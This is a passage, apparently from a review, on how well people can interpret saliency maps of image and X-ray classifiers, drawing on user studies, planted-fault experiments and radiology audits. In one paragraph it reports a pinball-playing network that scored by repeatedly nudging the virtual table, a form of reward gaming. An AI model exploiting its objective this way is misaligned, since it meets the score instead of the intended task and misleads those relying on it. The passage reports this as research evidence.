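| Gradient times input | (½, 0, ½, 0) | (½, 0, ½, 0) |
| Gradient, absolute values | (½, ½, ½, ½) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| Gradient with signs | (½, ½, ½, ½) | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
| Output for an all-white strip | 2 | 0 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients with a black baseline give the same scores as gradient times input here, so they can't distinguish the models either. The gradient with its signs can. So the claim that different computations can give the same map is correct, but not every kind of map hides the difference. A reader who already suspects stripes can choose a map that keeps the signs, or paint the strip white and read the output, but a reader who doesn't suspect them has no reason to do either.

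In a well-known example from a real classifier, Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a Siberian husky, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look nearly identical, although nothing about the dog is a sensible reason to call it a flute. Rudin concludes that a user who knows which part of an image a network uses still does not know what the network does with that part.

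Both maps could be correct. The score for "transverse flute" has to depend on something in the photograph, and the dog is the main thing in it. Scaling may also have hidden a large difference in strength between the maps. Printing the two scores beside them would show that "transverse flute" scored much lower than "husky", but a viewer still wouldn't know whether the eyes, the markings or the shape of the head made the model choose "husky".

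One photograph can't show how often this happens. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" differ clearly because the two animals stand in different places. Location helps much less when the evidence for competing classes is in the same place, as when a model has to identify the breed of a single dog.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Sometimes the reader can easily supply the reason. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, and in the other two the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf.

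The students first saw the predictions alone and then with LIME's explanations. Each time, they said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

The experiment had no control group. Every student looked at the same photographs and answered the same questions twice, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look without any explanation. Nobody saw explanations of a good classifier, so part of the fall in trust could come from seeing any explanation, rather than from recognising a fault. The maps probably helped, given the large jump from 12 to 25, but the experiment can't show by how much.

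Even here, the students did not have to identify the cue exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as snow "or light background at the bottom", and they counted any mention of the background as correct. LIME would highlight the same region whether the classifier responded to snow or to brightness. The difference matters to a developer, because a classifier that responds to brightness might also call a husky on pale sand a wolf. The students' answer was enough to justify rejecting the classifier, but perhaps not enough to repair it.

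### Which question the map answers

A reader must also know which question the map answers. *CDeepEx* (Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues) distinguishes asking why a classifier chose its answer from the contrastive question of why it chose that answer over another. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this distinction the reference frame, which is either a single answer ("Why husky?") or a comparison ("Why husky and not Shih-tzu?"). It adds a second distinction, granularity, which is either one class or a group of classes ("Why dog?").

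To adapt an existing method to these questions, they change the target score and leave the rest of the method mostly as it was. For a comparison, they subtract one score from another, and for a group, they add up the scores of its classes. Suppose a model knows only two breeds of dog and one class for cats. Hiding the muzzle lowers the scores for "husky" and "Shih-tzu" by 3 each. Hiding the eyes lowers "husky" by 2 and "cat" by 1. Occlusion then gives these results:

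| Question | Target score | Muzzle | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | husky | 3 | 2 |
| Why husky and not Shih-tzu? | husky − Shih-tzu | 0 | 2 |
| Why dog? | husky + Shih-tzu | 6 | 2 |
| Why dog and not cat? | husky + Shih-tzu − cat | 6 | 1 |

The muzzle matters most for three of the questions and not at all for the other. The map for "Why husky?" is correct, but a reader who takes it as an answer to "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" will wrongly conclude that the muzzle distinguishes the breeds.

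Changing the target score is easy, but the formula needs to be chosen carefully. For "Why sports car and not other cars?", Elisha and colleagues subtract the summed scores of the other nine cars from the sports car score. If the wheels add 1 to each car's score before softmax, their result is 1 − 9 = −8, so the map would mark them as strong evidence against "sports car" even though they don't favour any car over another. Subtracting the average of the nine other scores would give zero, which fits the question better.

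Elisha and colleagues compared explanation methods on four models and three image collections, but used only automatic scores, so it remains untested whether people misread maps less often when told which target score each map explains. Still, readers can't work out that score from the colours, so a map that doesn't name it leaves out information its maker has and could easily state.

### How people read and misread maps

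By this argument, readers have to supply the reason themselves, but they may not notice when there is no good one. Rahimi and Jain (2022) tested this in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, using ten product and restaurant reviews that a language model had classified as positive or negative. In five reviews, they highlighted the five words with the highest gradient scores. In the other five, they highlighted random words, excluding the top five. They asked 56 people whether the highlighted words strongly suggested the model's classification.

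On average, people accepted 4.02 of the five real explanations but rejected only 2.41 of the five random ones, which had nothing to do with the model's gradient, so they accepted about half of the random ones. Their average score was 6.43 out of 10, while someone who accepted everything would have scored 5.

Rahimi and Jain suspect, but did not test, that people invent links between the highlighted words and the prediction, which would also cast doubt on people's acceptance of the real explanations. The model was about 95% accurate on its test data, so its predictions were probably right, and some people may have approved of the classification rather than the words. A random selection can also include words that express an opinion. The figures are rough because they come from ten reviews with no significance tests, but they give little reason to hope that people will spot a meaningless map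 by themselves, even when its parts are words.

With images, people tend to tolerate maps that cover too much. Participants in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues judged nine versions of each map. On average, they accepted 3.59 versions when the map covered the object but also spread far beyond it, compared with 2.41 when it stayed mostly on the object but missed much of it. They did this even though the instructions asked them to check that the colour both covered the object and was largely limited to it. The preference was strongest for contour lines and heatmaps, where people can treat fainter areas as unimportant.

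Viewers this lenient could miss a spurious cue. If a map covers a cow and much of the grass around it, many viewers will probably accept it as a map of the cow, although the grass may have produced the score. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model's answer is "grass" but the map fits the dog so well that a person expects "beagle". But their experiment doesn't show how often people draw the wrong conclusion about a model. The researchers chose maps whose fit was ambiguous, and viewers would presumably be less lenient with clearer ones.

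How much a highlighted region tells people also depends on the method and the kind of picture. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues covered all but the most important 5% of each of 60 photographs of objects, indoor scenes and landscapes, then asked people whether the visible piece matched a label such as "lighthouse". Grad-CAM chose the visible piece in one condition, and XRAI, which combines integrated gradients with a program that divides the image into regions, chose it in another. The other two conditions used earlier participants' eye movements or drawings.

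In the second of their experiments, a wrong label always came from the same kind of picture, so that "windmill" might appear before a piece of a lighthouse. Half the labels were correct, so guessing would produce 50% errors. The 24 participants made the following errors:

| Source of the visible piece | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
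| Drawings | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

Grad-CAM did worst on objects, and XRAI did worst on indoor scenes. Müller and colleagues found plausible reasons for this in the pictures. Grad-CAM often selected the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and left the more distinctive top hidden. XRAI tended to select areas with clear edges, such as a computer monitor, which looks like a plain dark square without the desk around it. In dining rooms, Grad-CAM tended to select the dishes on the table, which make the room easy to recognize.

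The researchers also gave the pieces to the classifier that the two methods were explaining. Largely the same Grad-CAM and XRAI pieces were easy for the classifier and for people to classify, but this was not true of the pieces that people had chosen. A region that makes sense to a person may therefore be of little use to the model, and a ranking of methods by how well people recognise their regions may not hold for the model or for another kind of picture.

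A map normally lies over a photograph the reader can see in full, so the reader would recognise the dark square as a monitor. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how hard it is to name the highlighted thing. It does not test the harder task of working out what the model does with that thing.

### Putting names to the regions

One reply to the argument is that a map can show what the evidence is as well as where it is. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group that proposed the two axes, divides a classifier's map among named concepts, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. The method doesn't require retraining the classifier or labeling the concepts by hand.

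ConEx has a language model list visual attributes for each class. A second program, which finds the region of an image that matches a phrase, then looks for these attributes in photographs of the class. ConEx keeps an attribute only if the program finds it in at least 15% of the photographs and the attribute covers enough of the object.

The next step is to find how the classifier represents each concept. ConEx takes 100 image pieces that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts, and records the classifier's internal activations for each piece. The difference between the two averages is the concept's vector:

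$$v_k = \mu_k^{+} - \mu_k^{-}$$

For a new photograph, ConEx uses this vector to weight the feature maps, much as Grad-CAM uses averaged gradients, and obtains a map of where the classifier detects the concept. It multiplies this by a map based on LRP, so that only places that also matter for the class stay bright. Finally, it blacks out the concept's region and measures the relative fall in the class probability:

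$$w_k = \frac{p(x) - p(x \setminus k)}{p(x)}$$

If hiding the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.2, the weight of "yellow beak" is 0.75. The final map is the sum of the concept maps, each multiplied by its weight.

This gives the reader a name for each region, but the name can be more specific than the evidence supports. Blacking out a yellow beak removes its colour, shape and texture together. The probability falls whether the classifier relies on the beak's yellow colour or its curved shape, so the weight alone doesn't justify the word "yellow". The concept vector has a similar weakness if the example pieces are always both yellow and curved.

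ConEx is also limited to the concepts on its list. Even if the language model had suggested "snow" for the classifier that separated wolves from huskies, the concept would probably have failed the test of covering the object, because the snow was in the background. Elisha and colleagues consider it a strength that their maps leave out spurious correlations, but a developer looking for a fault needs to see any spurious cue the classifier uses.

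ConEx did better than eight other methods in deletion and insertion tests, although it has an advantage there because it also hides regions to set its weights. Another test used artificial birds whose parts a program can remove one at a time. ConEx scored 0.64 for correctness and Grad-CAM 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 means no relation between a part's importance in the map and the effect of removing it. These scores convert to rank correlations of 0.28 and 0.12, so even ConEx's ranking of the parts matched their actual effects only weakly.

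Elisha and colleagues also showed each of 58 participants a photograph with one concept highlighted and asked them to find the matching concept among five candidates from the same class. Participants could choose up to three candidates or none. Selection accuracy was 72.13% for ConEx, compared with 58.47% for ACE and 34.32% for MCD, two earlier methods that also explain a classifier through concepts. Participants found only 70.48% of the ConEx concepts recognisable.

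These results show that people recognise ConEx's concepts more easily than those of the two older methods. No participant used a plain saliency map for comparison, and none had to explain the classifier's answer or predict what it would do next. The study therefore doesn't show whether named concepts help a reader find the right reason for an answer. For now, ConEx can map concepts in single photographs only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, it can rank the concepts that matter to a class as a whole but can't show where they appear in a particular image.

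## Who can read a map: developers and domain specialists

The claim that reading a saliency map takes expertise can refer to two kinds of knowledge. Developers know how classifiers learn, which shortcuts they tend to take and how to rerun a model on an altered image. Domain specialists, such as radiologists, know what the pictures show. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer whose classifier relies on a hospital tag in the X-ray to detect knee arthritis. If a map highlights the tag, she can remove it and see whether the output changes. A radiologist may not know how to do that, but can say that the tag has nothing to do with arthritis.

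Anyone could tell that a tag is a spurious cue. A change in brightness beside the joint is harder to judge because it might be a sign of disease or an effect of the scanner. Adebayo and colleagues accept that deciding whether a cue is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

### The source tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very accurately. The deep network's LRP map marked the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest on a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

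The researchers then tested whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, as the map had indicated. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell significantly, while the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Ordinary accuracy figures had not revealed the fault, presumably because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs.

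This is a success for saliency maps, but the conditions were favourable. A tag is a separate object with an obvious meaning, so once the developers knew where the evidence was, they could easily guess what it was. They also had a sound model for comparison and could check their guess by altering the photographs.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that played a pinball video game. Late in training, its maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. In the recorded games, the network scored by moving the ball close to a switch and then nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled over the switch repeatedly. Anyone who knows a little about pinball can see the problem, because a real machine stops play after a few strong nudges, but someone who cared only about the score would have no reason to object.

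Lapuschkin and colleagues call reading maps one at a time laborious and costly, so they developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which computes a map for each photograph of a class and sorts similar maps into groups for a person to inspect. It found four groups for the horse photographs. The Fisher vector classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two, it relied on the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other.

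The same analysis found a fault in the deep network. For some photographs of aeroplanes, the network relied on the padding, the border that software adds to make a photograph square, which was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes. Changing how the software filled this border strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed this earlier when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. A developer who stopped after finding the source tag would have chosen the deep network as the sound model.

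Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on which maps a developer looks at. If a share $p$ of the images contains a cue, the probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ randomly chosen images is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a fifth of the horse photographs carry a tag, a developer who looks at five maps has a 67% chance of seeing at least one tagged photograph, and one who looks at 20 has a 99% chance. If the cue is in only 1% of the images, the chance with 20 maps is 18%, and it takes 299 maps to reach 95%. The developer must also notice the cue, which is far from certain, as the padding example shows.

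### Faults planted by researchers

The horse photographs are a single case, and developers who find nothing in saliency maps rarely publish that result. Experiments with planted faults are a fairer test, because the researchers know which faults are there to find.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. Given only the backgrounds, the network labelled 97% of them as the animal they had been paired with, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They then compared the saliency maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked only the background. On the SSIM scale, where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.1.

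All 15 methods scored much higher on a second comparison, from 0.78 to 0.98. One SmoothGrad variant rose from 0.075 to 0.98. But the second comparison weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the empty background, so each method was partly compared with itself. The first comparison is therefore better evidence, and it still suggests that most of the maps contained useful information about the fault.

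The maps were less useful for finding other faults. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared each affected image's map with one from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer could hardly find wrong labels this way. In another test, they gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other kinds of images. For many methods, the maps looked so similar to those of a network trained on clothing that even an expert couldn't tell them apart by eye, although the rankings of the pixels barely matched.

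Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and maps made with one of three methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These were the median ratings:

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
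|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned the backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same for the sound classifier and the one that had learned the backgrounds. With all three methods, most participants said the background classifier's maps did not highlight the part they had expected, yet some still recommended that classifier. Participants rejected the classifiers with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

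People can tell a pug from a beagle without a saliency map. A map could help most when a classifier gives the right answer for a bad reason, but the participants were least certain in these cases. The researchers point out that people may rely less on predictions in a field they don't know. A layperson can't check a diagnosis as easily as a dog's breed, but probably can't judge a saliency map of an X-ray very well either.

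### Cues that nobody suspects

In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues turned to the harder problem of a cue that the developer doesn't know about. They used a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, and added each to the training images of a single class. The tag, for example, went on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they took images without it that the model had assigned to other classes, added the cue and ran the model again:

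$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{new output} = j \mid \text{old output} \neq j)$$

Here $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. If adding the tag to 100 such X-rays moves 90 of them into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for any cue, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all of them.

The first case was a developer who had only ordinary images without the cue. If a model that relies on the cue produces maps that look like a normal model's on these images, the developer has no reason to suspect anything. None of the methods tested could reliably reveal the difference. This is unsurprising for saliency maps, since a map can't highlight a cue that is not in the image.

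The second problem is false alarms. When the researchers gave a normal model images containing a cue, the maps sometimes indicated that the model relied on the cue when it did not. A developer who already suspects the tag could easily fall into confirmation bias and take such a map as proof, because it does highlight the tag. The test with the Ferrari avoids this mistake by measuring whether the tag changes the output.

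The paper also reports a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, another type of explanation, or only the model's predictions. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect the fault. Among those warned, only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance.

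The maps' failure in the warned group is the more surprising result, because the researchers' measurements showed that attribution methods could pick out visible cues such as the tag. It also contrasts with the uncontrolled wolf and husky experiment, in which most students identified the snow, a much more obvious cue than a blurred background. The two results are compatible if maps help people notice large, familiar cues but often fail with less obvious ones.

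*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. But a score for an explanation method doesn't show whether a developer would notice the difference.

Data scientists have a similar difficulty with tables of data. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a study by Kaur and colleagues, who tested whether people could find errors in data using SHAP or generalised additive models, a type of interpretable model. To simulate missing values, they changed the ages of 10% of the adults with incomes above $50,000 to the average age, 38. Only 4 of 11 users mentioned the missing values, and 3 mentioned a second problem, redundant features.

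The 2022 paper then replaced the human users with a program. The program could detect the missing values from the explanations, but not when it saw only a few examples. The users may therefore have overlooked information that was there, or looked at too few examples. SHAP explanations for tabular data are charts rather than saliency maps, but a developer who inspects only a handful of maps faces the same problem.

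Planted faults may not represent real ones. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current evaluations might not transfer to real-world scenarios. A developer at work has more time than a study participant and can look through the training data, but real cues may be harder to see than a tag. Adebayo and colleagues mention a classifier for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. The scanner type may affect the whole image, so a map may have no particular place to highlight.

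They advise making maps of images that contain the suspected cue, for the class the cue is thought to predict. The map is therefore not much use until the developer suspects a cue. Domain specialists can help, since someone who works with X-rays every day may know which hospitals add tags and which patients have portable scans.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Radiologists can also judge whether the highlighted part of an X-ray shows disease. Many studies compare maps with outlines that radiologists have drawn around the diseased area. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the highest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of 520 findings when the classifier was a convolutional network, and for 38.1% when it was a vision transformer. The points that radiologists marked as most representative fell inside the outline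 88.8% of the time, so disagreement among radiologists explains only a small part of the maps' misses.

The same paper gives results for all the annotated findings in three collections:

| Collection | Findings | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center, USA | 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| Stanford Hospital, USA | 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% |
| Two hospitals in Vietnam | 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% |

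Results varied widely by disease. The convolutional network's maps located an enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases in the NIH collection, but thickening of the lung's lining in only 5.3% of cases in the Vietnamese one. A heart is easy to locate because it is large and nearly always in the same place. The transformer's lower figures may be partly due to how Grad-CAM was adapted to it.

A poor match with the outline has at least two possible causes. The classifier may have used the wrong evidence, or the map may describe the classifier badly. A radiologist who sees the map highlight a healthy part of the lung can't tell which.

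Another possibility with vision-language models is that the model barely uses the image. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) found that no method tested on such models placed more than 22% of a map's total score inside the radiologists' outlines. For one model, MedGemma, a box around the disease contained 3.7% of the attention, less than boxes placed elsewhere. Maps of ordinary chest X-ray classifiers did clearly better than chance, so the images and measurements do not explain the poor results.

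The paper also cites earlier work in which another medical model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer from the text alone 99.1% of the time. An accurate map of such a model is unlikely to mark the disease. A radiologist might reject the map as wrong, although the actual problem is that the model ignores the X-ray.

A radiologist can sometimes see that a saliency map marks the wrong part of an image. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 attention maps from a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. They considered 54.3% of the maps clinically acceptable and gave 26.7% the lowest grade, mostly because those maps marked medical hardware, such as pacemaker leads, instead of the disease. A radiologist can recognise a pacemaker as irrelevant to the diagnosis, but someone with access to the model would still have to remove it from the image to learn whether it affected the output.

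Acceptable maps also don't guarantee good decisions. On 100 X-rays, the system's urgency levels matched an independent radiologist's only slightly better than chance (weighted kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Some developers report much better results for their own systems. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a Thai system whose maps located 77.9% of the lesions in 4,549 X-rays and averaged 0.58 false marks per image. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a commercial model's hit rate as 90.2% on chest X-rays and 78.7% on images of fractures. These figures can't be compared directly with those above, because the images and the definitions of a hit differ.

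The Thai system's figure depends on a common measure of overlap, intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|M \cup R|}$$

Here $M$ is the area the map marks and $R$ is the area inside the radiologist's outline. A lesion counts as found if the IoU is at least 0.5. Suppose the outline contains 100 small squares. If the map marks 60 of them and nothing else, the IoU is 0.6 and the lesion counts as found, although the map leaves out 40% of the lesion. If the map marks all 100 and another 150 around them, the IoU is 0.4 and the lesion counts as not found.

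The Harrison.Rad report argues that overlap is the wrong way to judge attention maps, because a model can attend to the right region without tracing the exact edge of the disease. The model's developers have an obvious interest in a more lenient standard, but the argument is reasonable. A doctor who wants to know where to look may well prefer a map that marks the right region, even if it doesn't trace the edge.

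### The Hyderabad audit

In a 2026 audit, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared the maps of four vision-language models with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays and asked two radiologists to judge the maps. According to The New Indian Express, MAIRA-2's maps overlapped most with the markings, but the radiologists preferred MedGemma's. The researchers suggest that radiologists may also want to see the area around an abnormality to judge how far the disease extends.

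An article in the Russian trade press, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps"), reports that on typical cases the models' maps located the disease no better than simple templates based on averages from many patients. A template marks the usual place for a disease without using the patient's X-ray. Evidence that MAIRA-2 and MedGemma were responding to the particular image came only from cases where the disease was in an unusual position.

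Suppose fluid collects at the bottom of the lung in 80 of 100 X-rays and somewhere else in the other 20. A program that always marks the bottom of the lung is right 80% of the time. If a model's maps are also right 80% of the time, the model may have found the fluid or may only have learned where fluid usually is. Only its maps for the other 20 X-rays can show which.

Researchers have found the same problem with ordinary photographs. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) cites a re-evaluation in which much of the reported progress in locating objects disappeared under fairer conditions, and a box drawn in the same place on every image was hard to beat. The high score for enlarged hearts may partly reflect their predictable position, since a mark in the middle of the chest would often be right.

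Syed Faizan, the principal investigator of the Hyderabad audit, suggests that the models may make a diagnosis first and then use it to place the map. When the researchers removed the diagnostic information, the maps became less accurate. This would fit the result for templates, since a model that has already diagnosed an enlarged heart needs only the heart's usual location to place the map.

Medical knowledge offers limited protection against misleading maps. A radiologist expects fluid at the bottom of the lung, so a map that marks this place will look sensible even if the model has not found any fluid there. The radiologist would have to choose unusual cases on purpose to discover that the model marks this place regardless. The preference for MedGemma should also be treated with caution, because it comes from two radiologists and 124 cases. It indicates which maps they found more convincing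 or useful, but not which maps describe their model more faithfully.

### Comparing experts with others

Few studies directly compare people with different levels of expertise. The audit with radiologists included no laypeople for comparison, and the students who looked for snow had all taken a course in machine learning. One exception is a study led by Susanne Gaube of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, in which doctors read chest X-rays with explanations from an AI system. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that doctors in internal and emergency medicine improved significantly when they saw annotations on the X-rays, while radiologists improved only slightly.

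If annotations required a specialist to interpret them, we would expect specialists to benefit more from them. The less specialised doctors probably had more to gain because they were more likely to have missed something. But an annotation that points to a finding is easier to use than a map of what influenced the model, and even the less specialised participants were doctors. The study also measured how well participants read X-rays, not how well they found faults in the model.

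Expertise helps with that task, but the useful knowledge is quite specific. The developers who found the source tag knew how to test a suspicion with an experiment, and a radiologist may know which cues to suspect. General experience with machine learning is probably not enough, since about half of the participants in the 200-person study had trained a model and the maps still did not help the group. There is no good evidence that people need either kind of expertise just to see which part of a picture a map marks.

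Neither developers nor domain specialists can get information from a saliency map that it doesn't contain. If a map highlights the edge of the heart, a radiologist can think of several medical reasons for it, but the map looks the same whichever reason is correct. A developer can find out more by altering the X-ray and running the model again.

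## Predicting the model: what user studies measure

Researchers can test whether saliency maps help people understand a model by asking them to predict its outputs. In forward simulation, a participant sees a new input and says what the model will output. An answer is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong, so if a classifier labels a husky as a wolf, the correct answer is "wolf".

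### Why prediction might show understanding

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) argues for testing whether people can predict a model's outputs. It reasons that people find a linear classifier easy to understand because they can work out roughly what it will output for any input. By the same standard, someone who understands the rules of a more complicated model should be able to apply them to new inputs. The test also replaces opinions with a score, so merely liking an explanation doesn't improve a participant's result.

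People can predict a model without understanding it. If a classifier labels 95% of photographs correctly, a participant can predict 95% of its outputs by naming the animal in each one. To prevent this, researchers can include many photographs that the model gets wrong. The map can also reveal the answer. If a method drew a red map for every "wolf" and a blue one for every "husky", participants could predict every output without learning how the model works. Colin and colleagues therefore showed maps only while participants were learning, not during the test.

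People can also understand a model without predicting every case. Someone may know that a classifier responds to snow but not how much snow makes it label a husky as a wolf. An engineer who has every parameter of a network still can't calculate its output in her head.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, treat prediction as one of several abilities that count as evidence of understanding. They call prediction a minimal requirement, because an explanation that doesn't help people predict a simple model under controlled conditions is unlikely to help them make decisions in practice. That seems right for anyone who needs to anticipate a model's outputs, but it is too strict for a developer who only wants to find one fault, since a map can reveal a source tag without making the other outputs easier to predict.

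### Cats and horses

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. Participants received £8 plus 50p for each correct answer.

The experiment had a 2 by 2 design. Half of the participants saw LRP maps, and some in each half saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest class scores. Before each prediction, everyone looked at 12 similar photographs from the training data, together with the network's answers. The network had correctly found the animal in six of them, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. The maps and bar charts accompanied only these examples, so participants had to apply what they had learned to the new photograph.

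Participants who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. This is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. If maps made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about 4.5% of such experiments (p = 0.045). Individual scores varied enough that the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 11 percentage points, so the true benefit could be negligible or quite useful. The bar charts had no significant effect.

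Even with maps, participants predicted the network poorly. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly, and missed it in the other four. Always answering "yes" would have scored 71.4%, well above either group. Participants had no reason to do this, since they didn't know the mix, but the comparison shows that 60.7% is a low score for this task.

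Participants' main mistake was to overestimate the network's accuracy, predicting that it would be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in only 42.9%. Across all groups, they anticipated 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from this breakdown, because they did not fully balance the order of the photographs and included none in which the network correctly reported no animal.

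The maps did change what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network responded to, 83.9% of the features named by those who saw maps were things a map can highlight, such as a horse's legs or outline. Without maps, the figure was 54.6%, and people mentioned colour and background more often. But a participant who knows that legs matter can't infer from that how far the score would fall if a fence hid them. The maps may also have drawn attention away from properties of the whole photograph, such as contrast. Alqaraawi and colleagues found the maps nearly useless when the network missed an animal, because they usually highlighted very little.

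The exact percentages depend on the choice of photographs. In pilot studies, participants found outputs almost impossible to predict when the score was close to the network's threshold and easy to predict when the score was high. Alqaraawi and colleagues therefore used photographs with scores in between. They tested only one network, one explanation method and two animals.

### Guessing the wrong label

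Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, studied only classification errors. They showed online workers a photograph with its correct label, told them that an algorithm had misidentified it, and asked them to pick the algorithm's answer from five options. The other four options were random labels from the 1,000 in the dataset. Some workers also saw five maps of the photograph: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from a method that finds the part of the image most important to the output.

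In the first experiment, workers with maps chose the right option 73% of the time, and workers without maps 81%. Because the two conditions used different photographs and most workers took part in both, Shen and Huang ran a stricter second experiment. It used the same 200 new photographs in both conditions and a separate group of workers for each. The maps again lowered accuracy, with 63% correct compared with 73% without them.

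Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by their apparent cause. These are the results from the second experiment:

| Apparent cause of the error | Photographs | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| It named another object in the photograph | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| The two classes look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| It relied on the setting | 18 | 41% | 59% |
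| The dataset's own label was wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Only the differences for lookalike classes and for the setting were statistically significant. People without maps did best on lookalikes, probably because only one of the five options resembled the object. They could guess the answer without knowing anything about the network. The maps may have distracted the other participants from this strategy.

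The result for errors caused by the setting is more surprising, because maps helped students find this kind of error in the wolf and husky experiment. In one example, the network labelled a bathroom with no curtain "shower curtain". A map can show that the network used the room, but the worker still has to guess which label it chose. This category had only 18 photographs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

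Shen and Huang acknowledge that showing five maps together may have made each less useful. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that maps can make predictions worse, but weak evidence of how one well-chosen map would affect them. It also does not show whether maps of earlier photographs could have taught people a rule, which Alqaraawi and colleagues tested.

### One test, three tasks

Colin and colleagues asked participants to predict a model's answers in three tasks, using the same procedure each time, which makes it easier to see when maps help. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each task. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Different groups learned with maps from one of six methods, with no maps, or with a control map that showed what stands out in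 the image, independent of the model.

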